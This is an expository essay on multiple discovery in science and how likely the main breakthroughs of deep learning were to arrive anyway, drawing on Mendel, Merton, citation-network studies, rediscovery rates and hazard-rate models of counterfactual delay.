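# Multiple Discovery in Deep Learning: Would the Breakthroughs Have Come Anyway?

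## What do multiple discovery, inevitability and counterfactual delay mean?

Multiple discovery, or simultaneous invention, is the independent discovery of the same thing by two or more people or groups. The history of science has many examples. Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers and that produced today's chatbots and image generators, also has many, including several of its central ideas. Each of these ideas raises the question of whether it would have arrived anyway, and how much later, if the person who gets the credit had done something else.

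The same question arises with Gregor Mendel's work on peas. From 1854 to 1863 Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno, in the Czech Republic), crossed varieties of pea that differed in some easily visible way, such as seed colour. The first generation of hybrids showed only one of the two forms. When those hybrids fertilised themselves, the missing form came back in about a quarter of their offspring. Mendel published the results in 1866. According to Müller-Wille's *Gregor Mendel and the History of Heredity* (2018), few people took notice until 1900, when three botanists, Hugo de Vries in Amsterdam, Carl Correns in Tübingen and Erich von Tschermak in Vienna, each claimed to have found the same regularities independently. Within a few years biologists were treating "Mendel's laws" as the foundation of a new science, genetics.

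A multiple is a discovery that two or more people or groups make independently, at the same time or years apart. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, was made only once. The counterfactual delay of a person or paper is how much later a result would have arrived without that person or paper. If the result came at time T and would otherwise have come at time T*, the delay is T* − T. Nobody can observe T*, but a multiple sets an upper limit on it. If the three botanists who arrived at Mendel's laws in 1900 really worked without his help, a world without Mendel would have had the laws by then, at most 34 years late.

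Many historians do not believe the textbook account of the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, in which three men unknown to each other worked out the laws and were startled to find Mendel's paper when they checked the literature. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) gives this account on its page *1900: Rediscovery of Mendel's Work*. Moore (2001), in *The “Rediscovery” of Mendel’s Work*, points to de Vries's crosses between hairy and hairless plants of the genus *Lychnis*. De Vries had counted 99 hairy plants and 54 hairless ones, close to two to one, and in 1897 he gave the ratio as two to one. In 1900 he gave it as three to one, Mendel's ratio. He also replaced his own terms, "active" and "latent", with Mendel's "dominant" and "recessive".

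Correns is a doubtful case too. He later wrote, in a passage that *Johann Gregor Mendel* quotes, "I thought that I had found something new". But he had mentioned Mendel's research in print in December 1899, and *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel’s birth* (2022) dates his first encounter with the paper to 1896. Zevenhuizen (1998), in *The Hereditary Statistics of Hugo de Vries*, writes that a minority of researchers have found evidence for de Vries's claim, and Zevenhuizen (2021), in *Recognizing Mendel*, still describes the outcomes of decades of study as various. If the sceptics are right, the rediscovery of 1900 came largely from reading Mendel's old paper, and the upper limit of 34 years no longer holds.

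### From Ogburn and Thomas to Merton

The American sociologist Robert Merton, who brought the word "multiples" into the study of science, found the main ingredients of the idea of multiple discovery in the work of Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) lists Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein among those who later came upon the idea, and remarks that its own history therefore confirms the hypothesis.

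In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are Inventions Inevitable?", the first well-known attempt at a catalogue, which listed some 150 cases. They thought that an invention combines existing parts, so many people can make it once those parts are available. Kevin Kelly's popular essay *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009) quotes them on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

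Ogburn and Thomas had shown that multiples happen often. In a 1961 paper, Merton went further and proposed that multiples are the normal case and that singletons, discoveries with only one recorded discoverer, need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, quotes the strong form of the hypothesis, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a singleton is usually a multiple that was cut short because one group published and the others read the paper and turned to something else.

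Merton argued that other people would have made a discovery if the first discoverer had not. One of his reasons is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, and hurrying into print makes little sense unless they expect somebody else to get there soon. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this argument among the more plausible. Another argument uses the English chemist Henry Cavendish, who left many of his discoveries unpublished. With no publication to stop them from looking, other people went on to make the same discoveries.

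These are good reasons to suspect that many singletons are hidden multiples. They do not establish that all of them are, and the strong hypothesis has an awkward feature: it is very hard to refute. If a second discoverer turns up, that is a multiple. If none does, publication must have forestalled one. To get anywhere with a particular case one needs some trace of the rival, such as a draft, a notebook, a talk or a submission date. Lists of multiples have a bias of their own, which Merton saw clearly. They record the people who succeeded. They usually omit everyone who worked on the same problem and failed, so a long list cannot by itself give the odds that a problem will fall. (Later researchers have tried to measure how common multiples are.)

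The opposing view, the heroic theory, holds that the basic advances came from a few geniuses and would not have happened without them. What Merton called the environmental theory treats those same people as dispensable. Merton thought both theories were indefensible when taken to the extreme. He argued that other scientists would eventually rediscover what a genius had found, but that it would take many of them, of varying talent, to replace that one person. On this account, a genius makes discoveries happen sooner, and the counterfactual delay is how much later they would have happened without that person.

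### Four claims in one word

People who call a discovery inevitable can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

The weakest claim is that someone would eventually have had the idea. This is hard to deny for a method that works or a true statement about nature, but it matters little if "eventually" could mean a century.

A more useful claim is that someone else would have made the discovery soon. Whether that is true depends heavily on how many people were working on the problem. Merton wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are attending to the problem, but he added that nobody knows how many investigators that is. If funders want to avoid duplicated effort and pay only one team to work on a problem, its solution may become "anything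 but inevitable" for a while. How soon someone else would succeed depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that someone else makes the discovery, given that nobody yet has.

Then there is the claim that the idea would have come in the same form. Mendel's three successors, publishing within three months of each other and with his paper to hand, could not agree on what he had found. As Müller-Wille shows, de Vries read two laws in it, Correns insisted there was only one, and Tschermak at first simply took over the empirical results. A wartime example points the same way. *Progression of the Inevitable* reports a comparison by the physicist and historian Spencer Weart of six teams that worked in secrecy from one another during the Second World War, in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States. All six arrived at the four-factor formula, which engineers use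 to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Their notation, their assumptions and the factors they emphasised differed. (The essay is careless in places. It suggests that Jean-Baptiste Lamarck might have replaced Darwin and Wallace, though Lamarck died in 1829. The comparison of the six teams is Weart's work and deserves more trust.)

The strongest claim is that the discovery would have had the same effect on the field. In Weart's comparison, four of the six teams largely left the formula aside as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of them made the bomb. So a person can consistently believe that someone else would soon have invented, for example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and that the field would have developed differently with that other version.

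### Four dates for one discovery

The date of a discovery is also ambiguous. It could be when someone had the idea, when someone showed that it worked, when someone published it, or when other people adopted it. These events can fall in the same month or decades apart.

Mendel's idea, demonstration, publication and adoption were well spread out in time. Nobody knows when he had the idea, though the statistician R. A. Fisher argued in 1936 that Mendel had it before he finished the experiments and designed them to demonstrate what he already believed. Mendel completed the demonstration by 1863. He presented it in talks to the local natural science society in February and March 1865, and the printed paper followed a year later. Adoption came only after 1900. Moore notes that copies of the paper went to more than 100 people and libraries and that botanists in several countries cited it, which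 counts against the usual explanation for the delay, that nobody saw it. Those botanists cited it as sound work on hybrids, which is what Mendel had written. Later readers, who had a different question, read it as a paper about heredity.

The length of a counterfactual delay depends on whether a discovery is dated by its publication or its adoption. Suppose that Mendel had never lived and, for the sake of argument, that the three botanists owed him nothing. His laws would have been published 34 years later but adopted at about the same time, because biologists did not use them before 1900 anyway. Both answers are correct, so an argument about whether an inventor "mattered" can go on for a long time when one side is thinking of publication and the other of adoption.

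In deep learning, an idea can come years before its demonstration because no computer can yet run the method at a scale where it works well. To see why scale matters, one needs to know roughly what a neural network is.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Its output is another list, for instance one score for "cat" and one for "dog". In between are units, each of which does a very simple sum. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

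y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights, b is a constant that training adjusts along with the weights, and y is the unit's output. A common choice of f replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The units are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs, and a network with many layers is called "deep". Without a function like f, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, which a single layer could compute.

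At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training changes the weights until the output is good. The usual method is gradient descent. The computer runs a training example through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error E. It then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower E, and how steeply. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

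w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the slope for that weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The process then repeats with the next examples, often for millions of steps.

Training a network takes a lot of calculation. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so processing one example takes a million multiplications, and finding the slopes takes about two million more. Researchers call the total amount of calculation "compute". Data matter because a network with many weights and few examples can reproduce those examples perfectly and fail on everything else. More examples make this less likely.

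Graphics processors, or GPUs, made large networks affordable. Engineers designed them to draw video games, which takes many simple calculations that depend little on one another. The calculations inside a network's layer are similar. In an ordinary layer, no unit needs the result of another unit in the same layer, so a GPU can compute thousands of them at the same time.

Faster chips and bigger datasets also bear on the question of inevitability. They are tools in Merton's sense, and they tend to reach many laboratories at about the same time. When an old idea becomes practical for one group, it may well become practical for several. How far that goes towards explaining the multiples in deep learning is something only the individual cases can settle. The main ones are these:

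- Backpropagation is the procedure that computes how each weight of a network affects its error, working backwards from the output, and it supplies the slopes that gradient descent needs.
- In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used two GPUs to train a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position of an image, and won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
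- A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that signals and gradients can pass unchanged, which made it possible to train networks with hundreds of layers.
- Attention lets a network take a weighted average over many items, such as the words of a sentence, with weights that it computes from the items themselves, and the transformer of 2017 is a design built mainly from attention layers.
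- A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data step by step, and can then make a new image out of pure noise.
- A scaling law is a formula, usually a power law, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute.
- A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem at length before answering.

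## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

How common multiples are in science helps us judge how inevitable any one of these breakthroughs was. The list by Ogburn and Thomas cannot show how common they are, because it omits discoveries that only one person made. To estimate the rate, researchers have had to take a whole population of scientists or projects and count how many had a rival.

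### Counting the rivals

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked American mathematicians and natural scientists whether another scientist had ever published a discovery before they could publish it themselves. He reported the results in *Competition in Science* (1974). Of the 1,947 people who answered, 63% said this had happened to them at least once, and 16% said more than once, according to the economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?*

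Those rates cover a whole career. For a single project, the best clue is a question about current work, to which 1.2% of respondents answered that somebody had already beaten them to it. Clancy assumes that respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which puts the risk over a whole project at about 2.5%. This is compatible with the career figure, since a scientist who runs 40 projects at that risk has a 64% chance of being beaten to a result at least once.

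A survey depends on what each respondent regards as the same discovery. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, allows a stricter test because it is clear whether two teams have solved the shape of the same protein. Journals require scientists to upload their structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive keeps each structure hidden until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) define a race as a case in which two or more teams uploaded structures of the same molecule before any of them could see a competitor's result. These uploads provide evidence of rival teams, which most case histories lack.

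Hill and Stein found 1,611 races that took place between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. (A 2020 draft of the study, which Clancy cites, gives 2.9%, but that is a share of proteins. Each race involves at least two projects, which would account for much of the difference.) The true share of projects with a rival must be higher than 5%, because Hill and Stein count a race only if both teams finished, which excludes cases where one team saw a competitor's paper halfway through and gave up.

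The same authors asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance of losing a race to a rival after submitting a paper but before publishing it. The average guess was 27%, about nine times the 3% rate found in the archive. This weakens Merton's argument from the hurry to publish, because scientists in this field expect rivals much more often than rivals appear.

Other databases give much lower rates. Michaël Bikard searched PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same brackets, reasoning that authors do this when two papers report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs. The papers in each pair tend to have similar texts and publication dates, and journals often printed them back to back. PubMed holds about 29 million papers, which suggests a rate well under 0.1%. But Clancy points out that a pair could only qualify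 if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Nobody knows how many of the 29 million papers could have qualified, so Bikard's pairs are useful for studying multiples but a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

The rate is even lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had applied first, so the patent office held proceedings to decide between applicants who claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 such decisions with about 6.3 million patents from roughly the same period, which gives a rate of 0.02%. This counts only the disputes that reached a formal decision.

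The estimates run from 0.02% to 5%, depending on how strict the criteria are for counting a pair. The survey and the protein archive have the clearest denominators, and both suggest that a few per cent of ordinary projects have a rival who reaches the same result at about the same time. Merton claimed that multiples are the normal case. These figures are far lower, but they do not refute him, because he thought that publication stops most rivals before they finish.

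### Important targets draw more teams

An average over all projects may be a poor guide to the transformer or backpropagation, because most papers are minor and few people would race to write them.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how much a protein's importance affects the chance that scientists will race to determine its structure. They measured importance by predicting how many citations each structure would get from what a scientist could have known before starting, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. They didn't use actual citations because a race could itself bring attention to a protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than structures at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. Scientists also finished the promising structures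 more than two months faster. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein varied how important a project sounded, and researchers from several fields expected more competition for the projects that sounded more important.

The effect is real but moderate. Since the 4-point difference is a 60% increase, only about one structure in ten was in a race even at the 90th percentile. Races may be much more common in extreme cases. Clancy notes that the most popular group of proteins in these data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Hagstrom's survey found a similar pattern, with the most-cited scientists also the most likely to have lost a discovery to a rival.

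Clancy, who also uses these rates to estimate how often an abandoned idea would go undiscovered for twenty years, points out that a discovery attracts rivals only if people can see its importance in advance. If a discovery looked like a curiosity beforehand but turned out to matter enormously, few people will have been trying to make it, and there may have been nobody else ready to make it. An idea's fame today is therefore weak evidence that several groups were pursuing it at the time.

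### Chance and the long tail

Some multiples have two discoverers and some have six, and how often each number occurs might be a clue to how multiples come about. In the 1970s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied this using the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare, independent events.

Suppose that many people could make a certain discovery, that each has a small chance of doing so within a given period, and that none affects the others. If μ is the average number of people who succeed, the probability that exactly k of them do is

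P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

With μ = 1, nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person does 37% of the time, two people 18%, three people 6%, and four people 1.5%. From one discoverer onward, the probability falls by a larger factor with each additional discoverer. Only about one in 450 multiples would have six or more discoverers, as the electric railway did.

The formula also gives the chance that nobody makes the discovery, e^(−μ). This chance shrinks as μ grows, so an inevitable discovery is one with a large μ. If 3% of the discoveries that anyone makes have two or more discoverers, and if μ is the same for all discoveries, then μ is only about 0.06, and about 94% of the discoveries within reach in any such period would go unmade.

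The weakness of the Poisson model is that it assumes a single μ. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, plotted the number of discoverers per discovery in four datasets: Merton's 264 historical cases, 1,434 collected by Simonton, 880 from the Protein Data Bank, and 624 that they identified in a large citation database with the help of a language model. In all four, multiples with many discoverers are much more common than a Poisson distribution allows, and a power law fits better.

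Li and colleagues conclude that the Poisson model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability. Their case against the Poisson model is convincing if μ is the same for every discovery. But pure chance can also produce a long tail if some discoveries have more people pursuing them than others. Suppose that nine discoveries in ten have μ = 0.5 and one in ten has μ = 5.5, which keeps the average at 1. Six or more people then make the same discovery about 80 times as often as when every discovery has μ = 1, though each person still succeeds or fails independently. Hill and Stein found differences of this kind among proteins. The long tail in the two historical collections might also come from how they were compiled, since a historian is more likely to hear of a discovery that six people fought over than of one that two people made quietly.

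The second half of the conclusion does not follow from the distribution. Whether discoveries are inevitable depends on the ones that nobody made, and none of the four datasets includes those.

### Does displacing the same paper make two papers a multiple?

For the citation database, Li and colleagues needed an automatic way to recognise a multiple, and they used the disruption index. This index measures whether later authors who cite a paper still bother to cite the older work behind it. It divides later papers into those that cite only the paper in question (Nᵢ), those that cite both it and something on its reference list (Nⱼ), and those that cite only the references (Nₖ):

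D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

If 100 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and its references, and 80 cite only the references, D is (100 − 20)/200, or 0.4. D is 1 if all the later papers cite only the new paper, and −1 if they all cite both.

Li and colleagues argue that a high D mainly shows that a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a D above 0.2, and grouped those that had displaced the same reference. They count each group as one multiple discovery because they think its papers did the same job in science. As support, they report that a highly disruptive paper shares a field label with its most-cited reference 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% for two papers drawn at random. This is weak support, because papers usually cite work from their own field whether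 or not they displace it.

Two papers that do the same job need not be independent. One team may have read the other's paper, or the two papers may solve different problems that the old paper left open. Grouping papers by a shared reference cannot rule out either possibility. Li and colleagues give one good example of independence and one poor one. In the good example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each displaced a 1931 paper by Kurt Gödel, and historians accept that they reached their results on the limits of computation separately. In the poor one, James Watson and Francis Crick displaced an incorrect model of DNA by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, and Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently. But Watson and Crick had seen X-ray data from Franklin's laboratory before they built their model, and the two papers appeared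 a few pages apart in the same issue of *Nature*.

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found another fault in the index when they investigated why some Nobel Prize-winning papers score so badly, as they report in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*. In November 1974 two teams, under Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and each paper cited the other. Later physicists cited both papers. Because each paper was in the other's reference list, the formula counted these later citations as a sign that physicists still needed the older sources. The mutual citations lowered the two papers' D values from 0.085 and 0.80 to −0.11 and −0.64, respectively.

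The same thing happened to Peter Higgs, whose 1964 paper on why particles have mass cites the rival paper by François Englert and Robert Brout. His paper's D fell from 0.28 to −0.27, while theirs is 0.15. By these figures, none of the four papers would pass the cut-off of 0.2 that Li and colleagues used, so a search for multiples with that cut-off would leave out both the J/ψ meson and the Higgs mechanism, which is a serious problem.

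It would also be of little use for studying deep learning, because Li and colleagues left conference papers out of their database, and deep learning researchers publish most of their main results at conferences. When the team asked 20 scientists to name breakthroughs, the 2017 transformer paper, which has a D of 0.03, was among the ten they named most often.

### Finding twins by their descendants

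Kim and colleagues built an alternative that uses the whole citation network. They give every paper two lists of numbers. The past vector represents the work the paper drew on, and the future vector represents the later work that drew on the paper.

A computer learns both from random walks. It starts at some paper, jumps to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and so on back in time, many times over. Training then adjusts the vectors so that a paper's past vector predicts which older papers turn up next on these walks. The predicted probability of meeting paper j soon after paper i is

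Pr(j | i) = exp(f_j · p_i) / Σ_k exp(f_k · p_i)

where p_i is the past vector of paper i, f_j is the future vector of paper j, the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the sum runs over all papers k. Two papers that lie on the way back from the same later work end up with similar future vectors. The authors measure disruptiveness by how far a paper's own future vector points away from its past vector. A single citation between rivals barely changes that, and both J/ψ papers score in the top 7%.

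True twins should have almost the same future vector, because later scientists use them for the same purposes. In a set of 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society, the known twins from the Nobel Prize papers were each other's nearest neighbours. The authors then collected all 18,417 pairs of nearest neighbours published in the same year. They could not read every pair, so they read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and judged that 64 of them, or 80%, were simultaneous discoveries.

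However, in 30 of those 64 cases, the same authors had spread one breakthrough over several papers. These are not multiples, because nobody else made the discovery. That leaves 34 of the 80 papers, or 43%. The evidence for those 34 is good, because their authors acknowledged a rival, in one case writing "Recently, we became aware of similar work". But the 80 papers are among the most famous in physics, and any set of papers contains nearest neighbours, even if no two papers report the same discovery. The study therefore shows that the method can find multiples, but it does not give a rate for physics.

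### Are multiples rarer in AI?

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the same method to AI and concluded that simultaneous discoveries are a tenth as common in AI as in physics. If that were right, it would seriously weaken the idea that deep learning's breakthroughs would have come anyway.

The data are 36,113 papers that researchers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences for deep learning. ICLR makes rejected submissions public along with accepted ones, which is a real advantage when looking for rivals who came off worse. Huang matched 77% of the papers to a citation database, kept only the citations from one ICLR paper to another, and trained past and future vectors on the result. From the 22,302 papers for which this worked, Huang took every pair from the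 same year whose future vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9, which means that they point in nearly the same direction, and then narrowed the pairs down:

| Condition | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, cosine of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers assigned to a topic | 162 |
| Both papers on the same topic | 4 |

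The drop from 482,850 to 334 shows how little information most of the vectors contained. Before that step, one of the two most similar pairs in the collection consisted of a paper about networks with taxonomies and one about least-squares regression. The computer had so few citations to learn from that it gave unrelated papers nearly identical vectors.

The remaining 162 pairs may not be much better. Huang's software had sorted the papers into 113 topics, and given the sizes of those topics, two of the sorted papers picked at random would share a topic about 2% of the time. So about three or four of 162 random pairs would share a topic, and four of Huang's pairs did. By that measure, the vectors were no better than chance at identifying papers on the same topic. Individual scores were also unstable. When Huang trained the vectors again with fewer random walks and in a different order, the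 new ranking of papers by disruptiveness was almost unrelated to the original one.

Huang also checked the candidates against citations. A pair passed if neither paper cited the other and at least 20% of the papers citing the less-cited one cited both. Of the 80 pairs with the most similar vectors, 61 (76%) passed. The 80% that Kim and colleagues reported measures something different, because they read the papers. In Huang's check, two papers with three citations each need only one citing paper in common to meet the 20% threshold.

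The ban on citing each other is also odd, because a citation between rivals is often the best evidence that they were rivals. The 34 physics papers qualified because their authors had acknowledged the competing work, and the J/ψ twins would fail Huang's check. The ban had little effect here, since it removed only 7 of the top 80 pairs. It was also applied after the search had already left only four pairs on the same topic, so it cannot explain why there were so few.

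The restriction to ICLR probably matters more. A multiple discovery can appear in these data only if both groups submitted to that conference in the same year and other ICLR authors later cited both. Many rivals publish at other conferences or only post their work online. The transformer paper appeared at NeurIPS, so no rival to it could have been counted.

Only one pair of papers on the same topic passed the check, and Huang calls it the first confirmed simultaneous discovery at ICLR. The two are robotics papers from 2023. Judging by its title, *Toward Learning Geometric Eigen-Lengths Crucial for Robotic Fitting Tasks* is about learning which measurements of an object determine whether it will fit somewhere. The other, *A Massively Parallel Benchmark for Safe Dexterous Manipulation*, seems to present a set of test tasks for robot hands. Both concern robots that handle objects, but it is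 hard to see what discovery they share.

ICLR 2023 had a much better candidate. Three papers by separate groups presented closely related versions of flow matching, a method of training image generators that is similar to diffusion. If each counted as a twin of the other two, they would make three pairs. The procedure did not confirm them as a multiple discovery, though some of them could be among the other three same-topic pairs, which Huang does not name.

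The AI and physics figures are not on a common scale. Huang's lowest figure, 0.20%, is the share of 483,809 raw pairs that passed the citation check, and most of the raw pairs were noise. The physics figure comes from 80 famous papers that people read one by one. Their ratio therefore does not show how much rarer multiples are in AI, or even that they are rarer.

One of Huang's explanations for the low count is worth keeping even if we reject the count itself. AI researchers post preprints online, often months before a conference, whereas structural biologists mostly keep their results to themselves until a journal publishes them. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of the structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate a paper early. Two teams can therefore spend months finishing the same work without knowing about each other. In AI, a group that sees a preprint a few weeks before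 it would have finished will cite it and change course, or drop the project, so the literature records only one discovery even though two groups were about to make it.

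## How can a delay be estimated from papers that appeared close together?

When a second group does finish, the time between the two papers is close to a direct measurement of the counterfactual delay. If the first paper had never existed and the second group had carried on exactly as it did, the field would have had the idea on the date of the second paper. That gap is enough to estimate the delay for that one idea, but it may have been short by luck. A rival who published a month after the first paper could easily have started the project a year later than they did. Drawing a lesson for other ideas therefore requires a model to estimate the typical wait.

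### From a hazard rate to a delay

The simplest model gives an idea a constant hazard rate h. In a short stretch of time Δ, the chance that somebody else publishes the idea is hΔ, and the chance that nobody does is 1 − hΔ. A longer time t consists of t/Δ such stretches, and multiplying their chances together gives (1 − hΔ)^(t/Δ). As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

P(nobody else has published after time t) = e^(−ht)

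and the mean delay is 1/h. With h = 0.5 per year, the mean delay is two years. Half of all delays would be shorter than 1.4 years and 8% would last more than five, so single delays vary widely around the mean.

If n other teams are working on a problem and each has the same rate λ, the overall rate is h = nλ, so doubling the number of rivals halves the mean delay. Merton's requirement that enough investigators attend to a problem means, in this model, that n must be large.

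Clancy imagines that a researcher drops an idea and that the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2–3% a year, roughly the risk of losing a race in Hagstrom's survey and the protein data. The chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is then between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54–67%, and the mean delay is 33 to 50 years. If the 2–3% is the risk over a two-year project, the yearly rate is half as high, and the chance of no rediscovery in 20 years rises to 74–82%. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12% and the mean delay is ten years. Clancy uses 10% to illustrate what might hold for important ideas, but nobody has measured the rate for them.

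He also tries to estimate the rate of reinvention from how often patent examiners reject an application because an earlier patent already covers the invention. He estimates that inventors reinvent at most about 8% of patented inventions over a later decade, or 0.8% a year, which would leave 85% of them without a second inventor after 20 years. He puts little weight on this figure because some later applicants may have copied the patented invention, and other people who could have reinvented it may have found the patent in a search and stopped.

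Clancy names two weaknesses of the yearly calculation. The rate may change over time, rising as knowledge around the idea fills in or falling as the field moves on. Rates also differ between ideas. Suppose one idea has a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year and another has a 1% chance. The chance of no rediscovery in 20 years is 12% for the first and 82% for the second, an average of 47%. Using the average rate of 5.5% for both ideas would instead give 32%. Applying one average rate to ideas with different rates therefore makes long delays look rarer than they are.

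### What one gap can tell

A pair of papers gives one waiting time, from the first paper to the second. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, the chance of another in the next month is always the same, so it does not matter how long people had been working on the problem when the first paper came out.

Suppose the gap is three months. The best single estimate of the mean delay, m, is also three months, because that value makes a gap of that length most probable. The estimate is very uncertain, since much larger and much smaller values of m are also plausible. The probability of a gap of three months or less is 1 − e^(−3/m), which falls to 2.5% when m rises to 118 months, and the probability of a gap of three months or more is e^(−3/m), which falls to 2.5% when m drops to 0.81 months. The 95% interval for the mean delay therefore runs from under one month to almost ten years.

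A single pair of papers is nearly useless for estimating the typical delay. A three-month gap would be expected if rival papers usually appeared within a few months of each other, but it could also occur if the typical wait were several years.

More pairs narrow the estimate if they share the same rate. For n gaps with an average of ḡ, 2nḡ/m follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. With four gaps, 95% of that distribution lies between 2.18 and 17.53, so the 95% interval for m runs from 8ḡ/17.53 to 8ḡ/2.18, or 0.46 to 3.7 times the average gap. The upper end of this interval is 8 times the lower end, compared with 146 times for a single gap. With 60 gaps, the interval would shrink to 0.79 to 1.31 times the average.

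### Four ideas that more than one group published

Many machine learning ideas are candidates for such a calculation because researchers post their papers on a public preprint server that records the date. Four ideas from 2013 to 2023 are good test cases.

The first is the variational autoencoder, a generative model that consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image into a short list of partly random numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from the list. After training, the decoder can turn a random list into a new image. The random step in the middle was the obstacle, because backpropagation needs to know how a small change in a weight changes the output, and a random draw has no slope. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round this with a substitution. Instead of drawing a number z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation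 σ, they drew noise ε from a fixed normal distribution and set

z = μ + σε

The slope of z is now 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, so the error can pass back to the encoder. A month later, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) presented the same training method in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, for networks with several random layers. They arrived at it partly through formulas for normal distributions that date from 1958 and 1964.

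The number of groups that made this discovery depends on whether we count the whole variational autoencoder or only the substitution, which is one part of it. In *The Concrete Distribution*, Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) credit the substitution to three groups working independently, the third being Michalis Titsias and Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla in 2014. Kingma and Welling also point to a similar substitution in a 2013 paper by Tim Salimans and David Knowles.

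Maddison and colleagues were working on the next problem along. The substitution works for numbers on a continuous scale but fails when a network has to choose one of several options, such as a word, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the choice as it was. They and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, published the same solution in the same month. Both groups began with an old recipe for choosing option i with probability πᵢ: add random noise gᵢ of a certain kind, called Gumbel noise, to log πᵢ for every option, and pick the largest total. They then replaced the picking with a smooth formula,

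yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

which gives every option a share of the choice. As the temperature τ approaches zero, the share of one option approaches 1 and the others approach 0. Apart from the choice of letters, the two papers have the same formula, which makes this about as clear a case of the same discovery as one could ask for.

The two groups used the formula somewhat differently and drew different conclusions about how good it was. Jang and colleagues reported that it beat all the other methods in their comparison. Maddison and colleagues tested it against a strong rival that Jang and colleagues had left out, and found that each method did better in some cases. Without Jang and colleagues' paper, the field would have had the formula at practically the same time, but with a more modest recommendation.

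The third case is the automatic captioning of images. In October 2014, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2014), in *Explain Images with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks*, joined a convolutional network, which processes the picture, to a recurrent network, which writes a sentence one word at a time and carries forward information from the earlier words. A team at Google followed in November with *Show and Tell* (2014), and Karpathy and Li (2014), at Stanford, in December with *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*. Their model also learned which part of a picture goes with which part of a sentence. A group in Toronto had a similar model. A follow-up from Mao's team, *Deep Captioning with Multimodal Recurrent Neural Networks (m-RNN)* (2014), cites more work of this kind, including a November paper by Xinlei Chen and Lawrence Zitnick. With this many groups working on the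 idea, losing any two or three of them would have caused little delay.

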